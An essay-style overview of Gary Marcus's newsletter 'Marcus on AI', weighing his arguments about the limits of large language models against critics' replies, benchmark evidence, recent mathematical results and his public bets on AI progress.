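# Marcus on AI: Gary Marcus's newsletter on the limits and regulation of AI

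## The newsletter and its case against large language models

*Marcus on AI* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. It began in 2022 as *The Road to AI We Can Trust* and appears on Substack, an email newsletter platform. It mainly criticizes large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers usually train further to answer questions, reason in steps and use tools. ChatGPT runs on LLMs. Marcus argues that these models are unreliable, that the companies behind them promise far more than they deliver, and that AI needs other methods. He also wants governments to regulate AI, above all through pre-deployment review, an official safety check that a system must pass before wide release. The newsletter also takes a position on extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all humans.

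Marcus, born in 1970, is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He wrote his doctorate at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and in his early research he studied why children say "goed" and "breaked". Researchers disagreed about whether these children had learned a rule (add *-ed*) or only a web of associations between sounds, and his later view of AI grew out of that dispute. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and in 2019 started Robust.AI with the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

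Marcus posts two or three times a week. Reletter's directory page *Marcus on AI* listed 524 issues by June 2026. Marcus's list of posts in *Marcus on AI* includes eleven between 14 October and 9 November 2026, most of them about the finances of AI companies. The newsletter had 103,000 subscribers in 2025, according to YesPress' *Gary Marcus*, and over 123,000 in late November 2026, according to Marcus's home page for *Marcus on AI*.

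The newsletter changed its name between the end of May 2024 and January 2025, judging by the dated entries in Philip Rubin's *AI Reading List*. Rubin gives no reason. The plainer title suits a newsletter that had moved well beyond how to build trustworthy AI and into copyright, elections and stock prices.

Marcus writes nearly all of the newsletter alone. His most frequent co-author is Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who co-wrote two posts in early 2023, including one on how not to test GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Davis mostly contributes by designing questions that need common sense, putting them to a model and publishing the answers. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni co-wrote a post in April 2023 against treating AI models like people.

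### The identity-function experiment

Marcus has argued since the 1990s, long before he started the newsletter, that human thought needs symbol manipulation, which means computing with explicit variables and rules, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. Deep learning works differently. Engineers train many-layered neural networks on data, and the networks learn by adjusting numerical weights instead of following written rules. Marcus holds that the usual kind of network does not learn symbol manipulation from examples. His favourite demonstration comes from experiments he ran in 1997 and published in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998).

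The task could hardly be simpler. A network sees a number in binary and must copy it, which is the identity function, f(x) = x. But every number it sees in training is even, so the last digit is always 0. The version in Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) gives results like these:

| Input | Seen in training? | What people answer | What the network typically answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | yes | 0010 | 0010 |
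| 1010 | yes | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0110 | no, but even | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1001 | no, and odd | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | no, and odd | 1111 | 1110 |

The network generalizes to even numbers that were not in its training data, but it fails on numbers that differ from all the training examples in one systematic way. Marcus describes those numbers as "outside the training space".

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), Marcus (2003) explains why. The network has four input nodes, one for each digit, a layer of hidden nodes, and four output nodes. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one node affects the next. After each example, the training method, back-propagation, compares the outputs with the correct answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

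Start with the last input node. The change to any weight leaving an input node is a product:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the input node

In every training example the last input is 0, so the product is 0 and the weights leaving that node stay at their random starting values. The network therefore learns nothing about what a 1 in that position means.

The last output node's incoming weights change according to the gap between its output and its target. Because that target is always 0 in training, each correction pushes the node toward 0. The other output nodes learn to copy their digits, but their targets don't appear in the equation for the last node's incoming weights. Some influence can pass through the hidden nodes, which all four outputs share, but it isn't enough because each output must still learn its own link from the hidden nodes. When the input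 is 1111, three outputs copy their digits and the last stays off, so the network produces 1110.

The network was working properly when it extended a pattern in its training data, where the probability of a final 1 was exactly zero. Marcus concedes that this induction is mathematically sound, though people make a different one.

Marcus tested whether the network just needed practice with the neglected digit. He gave a network an extra input that told it whether to copy a number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, so the last digit was switched on many times during training, and then to copy only even numbers. It still could not copy 1111.

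People can extend a pattern to unfamiliar items from infancy. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, such as *ga na ga*, and then tested them on sentences made of new syllables. The infants looked longer when the new sentences broke the pattern. Marcus infers that the mind has something like variables. It can form the rule "output equals x" and apply it to any value of x, including values it has never encountered. This requires distinguishing variables from their values, binding the two together, and having operations that work on any value.

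In the chapter, he rejects the claim that neural networks cannot represent rules. A network that represents a whole number on a single input node, connected to a single output node by a weight of 1, can copy any number. Even the four-digit network could copy 1111 if someone set its weights by hand. The problem is the weights that back-propagation learns from restricted examples.

For the same reason, the result does not carry over automatically to the models of 2026. Marcus notes that success or failure depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the problem and encodes the numbers. The proof relies on each digit having its own separately trained connections. LLMs use a design called the transformer, which applies the same weights at every position in a text, including the first and last digits of a string. Their training text is also full of odd numbers and of things copied from one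 place to another. Marcus thinks the underlying weakness persists anyway. He told the interviewer Leah Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that six Apple researchers had found "basically" the same thing in large models, which performed well near their training data and broke down far from it. That may be so, but only tests of the new models can establish it, not the equations of the 1990s.

### From *The Algebraic Mind* to "hitting a wall"

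This was mainly a quarrel among psychologists for a decade after *The Algebraic Mind*. It became one about technology after 2012, when deep networks began to win image-recognition contests. Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. It needed enormous amounts of data, transferred poorly to changed conditions, and struggled with nested structure and open-ended inference. It was also opaque, made little use of existing knowledge, did not separate cause from correlation, assumed a stable world, was easy to fool, and was hard to engineer with. He traced many of these limits to the networks' failure outside the training space. One piece of evidence came from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a single irrelevant sentence to reading-comprehension passages and saw the average accuracy of sixteen models fall from 75% to 36%.

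The paper called deep learning "one tool among many", good at perception, and proposed keeping it and combining it with symbolic systems, which are better at inference. It also suggested that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall".

*Rebooting AI* (2019), written with Davis, presented the case to general readers and called for machines with "deep understanding", able to say who did what, where, when, why and how. Marcus then proposed a four-part research programme: hybrid architectures, large stores of partly abstract and causal knowledge, reasoning, and internal models of the world. As evidence, he used completions by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When a prompt described clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, GPT-2's completion placed them "at my mom's house". It also gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after six had sat there, two had left and three had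 joined.

In March 2022, shortly before the newsletter began, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. It opens with a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now" because machines would outdo them within five years. Radiologists were still at work in 2022. Defenders of deep learning responded to the essay immediately, and its title has been associated with Marcus ever since. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again.

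The frog and dry-cleaning examples come from a model that nobody now uses for serious work, and the sixteen reading systems are older still. The texts remain relevant for their claims about the method.

### The four claims

There are four of them, and although Marcus often runs them together, each could be true while the others were false.

*Hallucination is intrinsic to LLMs.* A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. An LLM produces true and false sentences the same way, by picking words that are likely to come next, without checking the result against the world. So, as Marcus put it to Hoffmann, you can't tell such a system "don't hallucinate" and rely on it to comply. The claim is strongest if it means that LLMs can't be guaranteed to tell the truth. Better training may make errors rarer, but nobody can write "be truthful" into the network as a condition that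 every output must satisfy. Programmers can write conditions of that sort into ordinary software, and formal verification, the mechanical checking of a program or proof against exact rules, can sometimes confirm that they hold. A low error rate would not refute the claim, but it would make the lack of a guarantee matter much less.

*LLMs lack dependable world models.* A world model is a system's internal, updatable representation of the things around it and how they behave. A video game, for example, records where each character is, updates that record after every move, and draws the picture from it. Marcus holds that an LLM approximates how people use language without reliably keeping such a record. His standard example is the river-crossing puzzle, where models have offered solutions that sound right but include absurd steps because, he says, they have no real representation of a man or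 a boat. Researchers have found traces of a map or a game board inside networks, but this does not yet refute his claim, because by "dependable" he means stable enough to reason with in unfamiliar situations. In 2014 he proposed a test in which a system watches a film that was not in its training data and explains why the characters acted as they did, or why a line is funny.

*Scaling alone brings diminishing returns and will not produce artificial general intelligence.* Scaling means improving a model by using more data, more computation and more parameters (its adjustable weights), without changing the basic method. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, though there is no agreed test for it. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, a post from the newsletter's first months, Marcus argued against Nando de Freitas of Google's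 AI laboratory DeepMind, who had declared on Twitter that AI was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!" Marcus replied that models had grown from millions of parameters to trillions and still made the kinds of mistakes that critics had described in 1988. He conceded that large datasets had so far worked better than hand-built knowledge in most domains, but wrote that it was "sheer inductive folly" to expect the same everywhere.

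By February 2025 Marcus was telling Fortune readers that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", a headline in the magazine's list of his essays, *Gary Marcus*. The word "pure" matters because developers have added much more than size, including training in step-by-step reasoning, web search and the ability to run code. If a system built that way reached AGI, Marcus could still say that scaling alone had not achieved it. The half of his claim about diminishing returns is easier to test, because the gains from extra data and computation can be measured.

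*Reliable AI needs symbolic components.* Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. Marcus cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which neural networks judge positions while a conventional search works through a tree of possible moves. He told Hoffmann that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose makers won a Nobel Prize, is another example. He claims only that hybrids might get AI "part of the way there".

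People disagree about how much a system must combine neural networks with symbolic methods to count as neurosymbolic, and the strength of the claim depends on the answer. In 2026, according to YesPress, Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since the LLM itself, and cited its "symbolic kernel" as vindication. If a conventional program wrapped around an LLM is enough, a large share of the AI products now on sale are neurosymbolic and the claim is easy to satisfy. *The Algebraic Mind* called for a learner that forms rules over variables for itself, a stricter standard that a chatbot with a calculator attached would not meet.

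### How the posts argue

A typical post responds to news. Someone at a large company announces a breakthrough, and within hours or days Marcus publishes a few examples of its failures, often found by other people, and explains why, in his view, the method was bound to produce them.

In "Nonsense on Stilts", from June 2022, Marcus argued that Google's chatbot LaMDA was not sentient. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had concluded that it was, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, had written of feeling the ground shift under his feet. Marcus called LaMDA "a spreadsheet for words". To be sentient, he argued, is to be aware of yourself in the world, and LaMDA only predicts which words fit a context. It talks about friends and family because people do, but it has neither. The post is unusual in giving no examples of the system failing. Marcus had asked Google for access to LaMDA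 and had not received it, so he argued entirely from how the system works. Fortune's *Google AI researchers sentient chatbot claims ridiculed by experts* (2022) reported the post alongside similar reactions from other researchers, and most of his colleagues agreed with him on sentience. Marcus also asserted in passing, with the same confidence, that no such system is "remotely intelligent", which is a separate and much more contested claim.

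In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific writing. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, advertised that it would generate a paper with references and formulas from a line of text. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus reproduced what users had obtained that same evening, including invented facts about bears in space, and linked to a longer set of trials on Davis's university web page. He called the results "pitch perfect and utterly bogus" imitations of science. He worried that when a model mixes sound statements with fabricated ones in the same fluent style, a reader can't separate them. The examples were picked for their absurdity, so they don't show how often Galactica went wrong, and the post gives no rate. Still, they embarrassed Meta, and three days after the launch LeCun announced that the demo was offline. According to *Bigshot chief scientist of major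 corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), he also complained that people could no longer have fun "by casually misusing it".

Marcus's argument about world models draws on Sora, the video generator that OpenAI unveiled in February 2024 and described as a path toward simulating the physical world. In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, he examined the few minutes of footage the company had released, in which a man vanishes after walking behind another man, wolf pups pop in and out of existence, and a chair floats. He noted that by the age of four or five months, human infants expect hidden objects to go on existing. A second post, *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, contrasted Sora with a physics engine, which starts from a list of objects and their locations, computes what happens to them, and then draws the view. Sora predicts images directly, so it tracks how the world looks rather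 than how it works.

OpenAI had chosen these clips itself, presumably as its best, so the glitches are stronger evidence than the Galactica examples. Marcus predicted that many such errors would be hard to remedy and that "more data won't solve that problem", because the data contain no vanishing people. When a later release had similar trouble, he repeated the passage in *Sora still appears to have trouble*, with an "I told you so". His observation is fair, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it, because an error can be absent from the data and still shrink as the data grow, much as a curve drawn through more points strays less between them. His conclusion requires the stronger premise that no amount of footage will lead a predictor of images to keep track of objects, and a few minutes of video from 2024 could not establish that.

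## What defenders of large language models answer, and what the evidence shows

Defenders of LLMs argue that the models' failures keep going away. Scott Alexander made this argument in *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He took nine prompts on which Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing and gave them to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that had defeated the original GPT-3, and the newer version scored four and a half. Alexander allowed that Marcus might still be right about intelligence, but objected that the examples couldn't show it, since a new model usually fixed each one within a year or two.

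Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that any given answer was now more likely to be right, but that the models still had no cognitive model of the world. Davis noticed that Alexander had re-run only the questions that the older models got wrong, so his test could detect improvement but not decline. Because an LLM's answers vary from run to run, some failures will turn into successes on a second try even if nothing has improved. On the full set of questions, Davis saw a much smaller gain. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

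Marcus and Alexander disagreed mainly about what a world model is. Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that it is only deeper pattern-matching, which people also acquire gradually. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some part of the brain that adults have. One child proves little about brains, but the logic is sound, because errors alone, however many, don't show whether a mechanism is missing or merely weak.

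In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had offered evidence, not proof. He gave an 80% probability that AGI will need symbol manipulation, while Alexander's figures implied 34%. Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. Developers have never run that experiment, because they kept changing the training as well as the size.

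### The image bet

Alexander had meanwhile made a bet about pictures with Vitor, one of his readers. Marcus was not involved. The bet tested compositionality, the ability to build a whole from parts in the right relations. This is one of Marcus's chief concerns, and in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* he wrote that it was mainly what he meant when he said AI had hit a wall.

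Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would produce ten images for each of five prompts, one of them for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. He announced victory after three months but had to retract it when outside evaluators passed only one of the five prompts. They passed two in January 2024. In June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right, and the judge, the writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won.

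In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but argued that it meant little because the prompts had been public for three years and developers could have trained on them. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander himself had reported a failure on a more crowded prompt. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

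Image models got steadily better at combining a few attributes, but in mid-2025 they still failed when a prompt combined many. Better tests would use new prompts with two, four or eight relations and measure how quickly accuracy falls. Alexander's account looks right if each new model can handle more relations before failing, while Marcus's looks right if models improve on old combinations but still fail at the same number of relations on new ones.

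### Hinton, and the critics from inside deep learning

Geoffrey Hinton goes further than Alexander and argues that LLMs already understand what people tell them, because a model has to work out what a question means to predict the next word of a good answer. On his account, the network turns each word into a large set of learned features, adjusts them to fit the context, and uses their interactions to predict what follows. He holds that understanding consists of this process, in people as well as in LLMs.

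In an interview on CBS's *60 Minutes* in October 2023, Hinton described a riddle he had given GPT-4. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. This is one success chosen by a defender of these models, so it is no better as evidence than a single failure chosen by Marcus.

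Other leading figures in deep learning have moved closer to Marcus, at least on the flaws of large language models. Yann LeCun said in May 2022 that scale alone would not be enough, and Marcus replied that they were "in complete agreement" on this point. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a system that learns a world model, largely by watching, and uses it to plan. He later left Meta to pursue that programme. Unlike Marcus, he wants both the world model and the reasoning to be learned by neural networks, with no symbolic component.

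Richard Sutton is an even odder ally, because people often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) against Marcus. It argued that methods that exploit more computation keep beating methods built on human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticized LLMs for imitating what people say. He said they have no goal in the world and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. His remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. For Sutton, adding hand-built symbols would repeat the old mistake of relying on human knowledge.

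Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once among the strongest believers in scaling, told Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. Marcus made a similar argument in 1998, but Sutskever hopes to solve the problem with a better way of learning. Marcus can fairly say that all three came to share his doubts about scaling, though none of them supports his proposed solution.

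### Has scaling hit a wall?

Garrison Lovely answers the claim that deep learning has hit a wall in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, which he published on 1 December 2026, about a year after writing it. He counts at least three walls reported in headlines: Marcus's in March 2022, another in late 2024 when reports said that bigger models were bringing smaller gains, and a third when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Measured capabilities kept climbing through all of them. He argues that this happened because each technique follows an S-curve, with slow gains, then fast ones, then a plateau, and researchers move to the next technique before the old one is exhausted. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a written scratchpad before answering, arrived just as gains from size were slowing.

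This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI progress has stopped, but it doesn't refute Marcus's narrower claim about pure scaling, because the progress it describes relies on more than one technique. His critics reply, as in the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, that reasoning models are still LLMs with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. That's also true, and the two sides mostly disagree about whether the added training counts as a new approach.

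In one sense, diminishing returns were there from the start. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that each tenfold increase in computation cut a model's prediction error by about 11%. Each further cut of that size therefore requires ten times as much computation as the last. Nobody could tell from the curve how useful a small fall in prediction error would be in practice.

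Marcus's post of 9 August 2025 called *GPT-5* "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". This was a fair review of the launch, and many journalists agreed, but it has proved a poor guide to where the models were heading. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 common-sense and trick questions, was once advertised as a benchmark on which ordinary people beat every model tested. Its makers have since struck out that claim, though their human baseline of 83.7% comes from only nine people. Within sixteen months of the post, models were also producing important new mathematics.

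To determine whether the improvement came from size or new training, a laboratory would have to publish results for one training recipe at several model sizes, with everything else fixed.

### The Apple puzzles

The newsletter's most-read post up to June 2025, with over 150,000 readers, was about an Apple study of reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and used a simulator to check every move.

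In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 onto it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and ten disks need 1,023.

Each model had 25 tries at each size and up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time, but hardly ever with eight. Across the puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models on easy versions, reasoning models did better on middling ones, and both fell to about zero on hard ones. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. They did no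 better even when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt.

Marcus wrote about the study in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* and connected it with his argument about the training space. He admitted that many people also fail at eight disks, but said we build computers so that they don't make our mistakes.

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the models stopped early because a full list of moves would be too long. But at ten tokens a move, by Lawsen's own estimate, the token limit allows about twelve disks, and the models failed at eight. Shojaee and colleagues added in a revised version of their paper that the first illegal move on the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255, which saving space would not explain.

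Lawsen was also right about the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple team had counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. The team dropped those cases and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions, so the River Crossing result is weak evidence. The same paper reported that models still stumbled at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

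Hanoi is the sturdier case, and the arithmetic of small errors explains a good deal of it. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and can't recover from a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect run at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model with a steady 1% error rate per move would look competent with five disks and hopeless with ten, even though it worked the same way in both cases. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels and found that their failures were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors. But the Apple team saw Claude go wrong before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with ten, which a constant error rate doesn't predict. Measuring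 the error rate per move at each size would settle whether the model is making random slips, which would keep the rate flat, or the procedure itself has broken down, which would make the rate jump.

If the trouble is slips, ordinary engineering can fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their program asked an LLM for one move at a time, threw out badly formatted answers, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong rival, the correct move wins with probability

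1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is right 99% of the time and the winning choice needs a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong choice is about one in 96 million, and a million-move run succeeds about 99% of the time. Small models without reasoning training were good enough, but people had already split the task into steps and supplied the program that kept count.

Marcus answered seven objections in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He granted that bigger models might do better, but said users can't know in advance which problem sizes the models will fail on, so they have to test everything. That is his best reply, and it holds for any system whose errors nobody can bound. He was less careful about code. Lawsen had found that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and Marcus called such solutions "a huge win for neurosymbolic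 AI", because code is symbolic. But a correct recursive program expresses the general rule for any number of disks. Writing one counts against the idea that a model only matches surface patterns, unless the model remembered the program, which is quite possible for such a famous puzzle.

### Hallucination and consistency

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful account of hallucination. It starts with a base model, an LLM trained only to predict text. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so the model will make errors wherever its training text gives it no basis for telling them apart. Birthdays are the standard example because they follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

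Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, give one point for a right answer, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and a guess that has probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

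"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. OpenAI's results on a test of short factual questions support this. Its o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The two models were right about equally often. Marcus is correct that base models hallucinate and that nothing guarantees a system won't. He overstates the case if by "intrinsic" he means that the rate can't fall far. But 26% is still a high error rate, and a model can decline only when it has some sign that it is unsure. Progress is best judged by the share of false statements among the answers a model does give, on new questions.

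Marcus's criticism has held up best on consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed on all the variants across repeated runs, their average fell to 85.8%. Weaker models fell much further.

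The starting questions were chosen because at least one recent model had failed them, so these are not error rates for everyday use. The top five models solved at least one question in every family when they had several attempts, so they seem to have the abilities but use them unreliably. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did with text. If LLMs lacked any usable model of the world, you would expect them to fail whole families of questions. But the difference between lacking an ability and using it unreliably may not reassure someone who wants to put an LLM in charge of a task unsupervised.

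### Mathematics and the dispute over symbols

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Marcus called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but he gave part of the credit to Alpöge, who had guided the work for months, and to the proof language Lean, which had checked it. He also credited Lean's library, mathlib, which had supplied over two million lines of mathematics that people had already put into formal code. He doubted that the method would carry over to medicine and business, which have nothing like these tools, and compared the moment to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

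He also wrote that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and called it "hardly elegant". He gave no source for the figure, and it is a poor measure of the argument's length. Kelly and colleagues describe Alpöge's result as a formalization in Lean 4, which is computer code that spells out steps a mathematician would leave to the reader.

Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but two results from the month before show how far AI can get with much less guidance. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Later that month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies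 a list of three-part conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and computer scientists had widely assumed that any method must take exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

These results make it very hard to argue that LLMs only recombine what people have written, or that a human expert must steer every discovery. They don't show reliability, since the OpenAI model made headway on fewer than one problem in ten. They also don't show that the ability transfers to fields without automatic checking, because a proof in computer science is as checkable as one in number theory. An advance of similar weight in such a field would answer Marcus's doubt. The Deep Blue comparison fits Lean and mathlib, which are as specialized as a chess machine, but not Claude. Deep Blue couldn't even play checkers, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out in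 2022.

Marcus can count an LLM that uses a proof checker such as Lean in his favour without changing his standard, which he set out before such systems were common. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, he said that an LLM working as one component of a larger architecture, alongside a symbolic memory, would count as a paradigm shift, and that he would feel vindicated if the field built bridges to traditional symbolic tools.

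Critics reply that using Lean doesn't turn a network into a different kind of mind, any more than it does a mathematician. The LLM chooses the strategy, invents the steps and writes the formal code, all of which it learned to do through deep learning. Lean checks whether the result is valid. Alexander's forecast excluded only a shift "centering around deliberate human addition" of neurosymbolic systems, and a tool that the model calls to check a proof hardly fits that description.

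An experiment could divide the credit between the model and Lean better than either side's argument does. Researchers could give the same model the same problems with and without Lean, then have people or machines check the finished proofs. If the model found almost nothing without Lean, the discoveries would depend on the combination, and Marcus would have a strong case. If it found nearly as much and only made more errors, the network would deserve credit for the discoveries and Lean for catching mistakes. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, found that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code a computer could check. The other 55% are some evidence for the second result, but they don't establish it, since the model may have used a checker along the way.

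Even that experiment would not show whether a model meets the stricter standard of *The Algebraic Mind*, which requires a learner to form its own rules. Testing that would require repeating something like the identity-function experiment on a current model, with an invented rule and without access to tools.

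## Marcus's predictions, bets and warnings of an AI bubble

Marcus has offered several times to bet money on his view of AI. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He offered $100,000 that in 2029 AI would manage no more than two of these five tasks:

- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
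- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer and others soon brought the pool to $500,000, according to Wadhwa and Marcus's *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), but Musk never answered.

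In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* he reported that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million. The terms heavily favored Marcus, who explained a few days later that he would win by naming one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. He added that he wouldn't take the bet either if he were Musk. Musk ignored that offer too, and his forecast proved wrong.

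### The Brundage bet

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. His and Marcus's post *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. If AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. Judges acceptable to both will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Using ten completely separate systems doesn't count. The list keeps four of the five tasks from 2022 and drops cooking, because the two men left out robotics.

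At these odds, if AI has probability p of passing, Brundage's average gain in dollars is

2,000p − 20,000(1 − p),

which is zero when p = 20/22, or about 91%. Marcus has the better side of the bet at any lower probability. Someone who thought AI had an 85% chance of passing, which would be a very bullish forecast, should still bet with Marcus. So if he wins, that will say little about how slow progress was. A win for Brundage would be far more informative.

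The eight-task threshold also favors Marcus. If AI had an 80% chance of passing each task, independently of the rest, it would have only a 68% chance of passing at least eight. Even if it either passed or failed all ten together, the chance would be 80%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet affects only the choice of charity.

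### How many tasks AI can do

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

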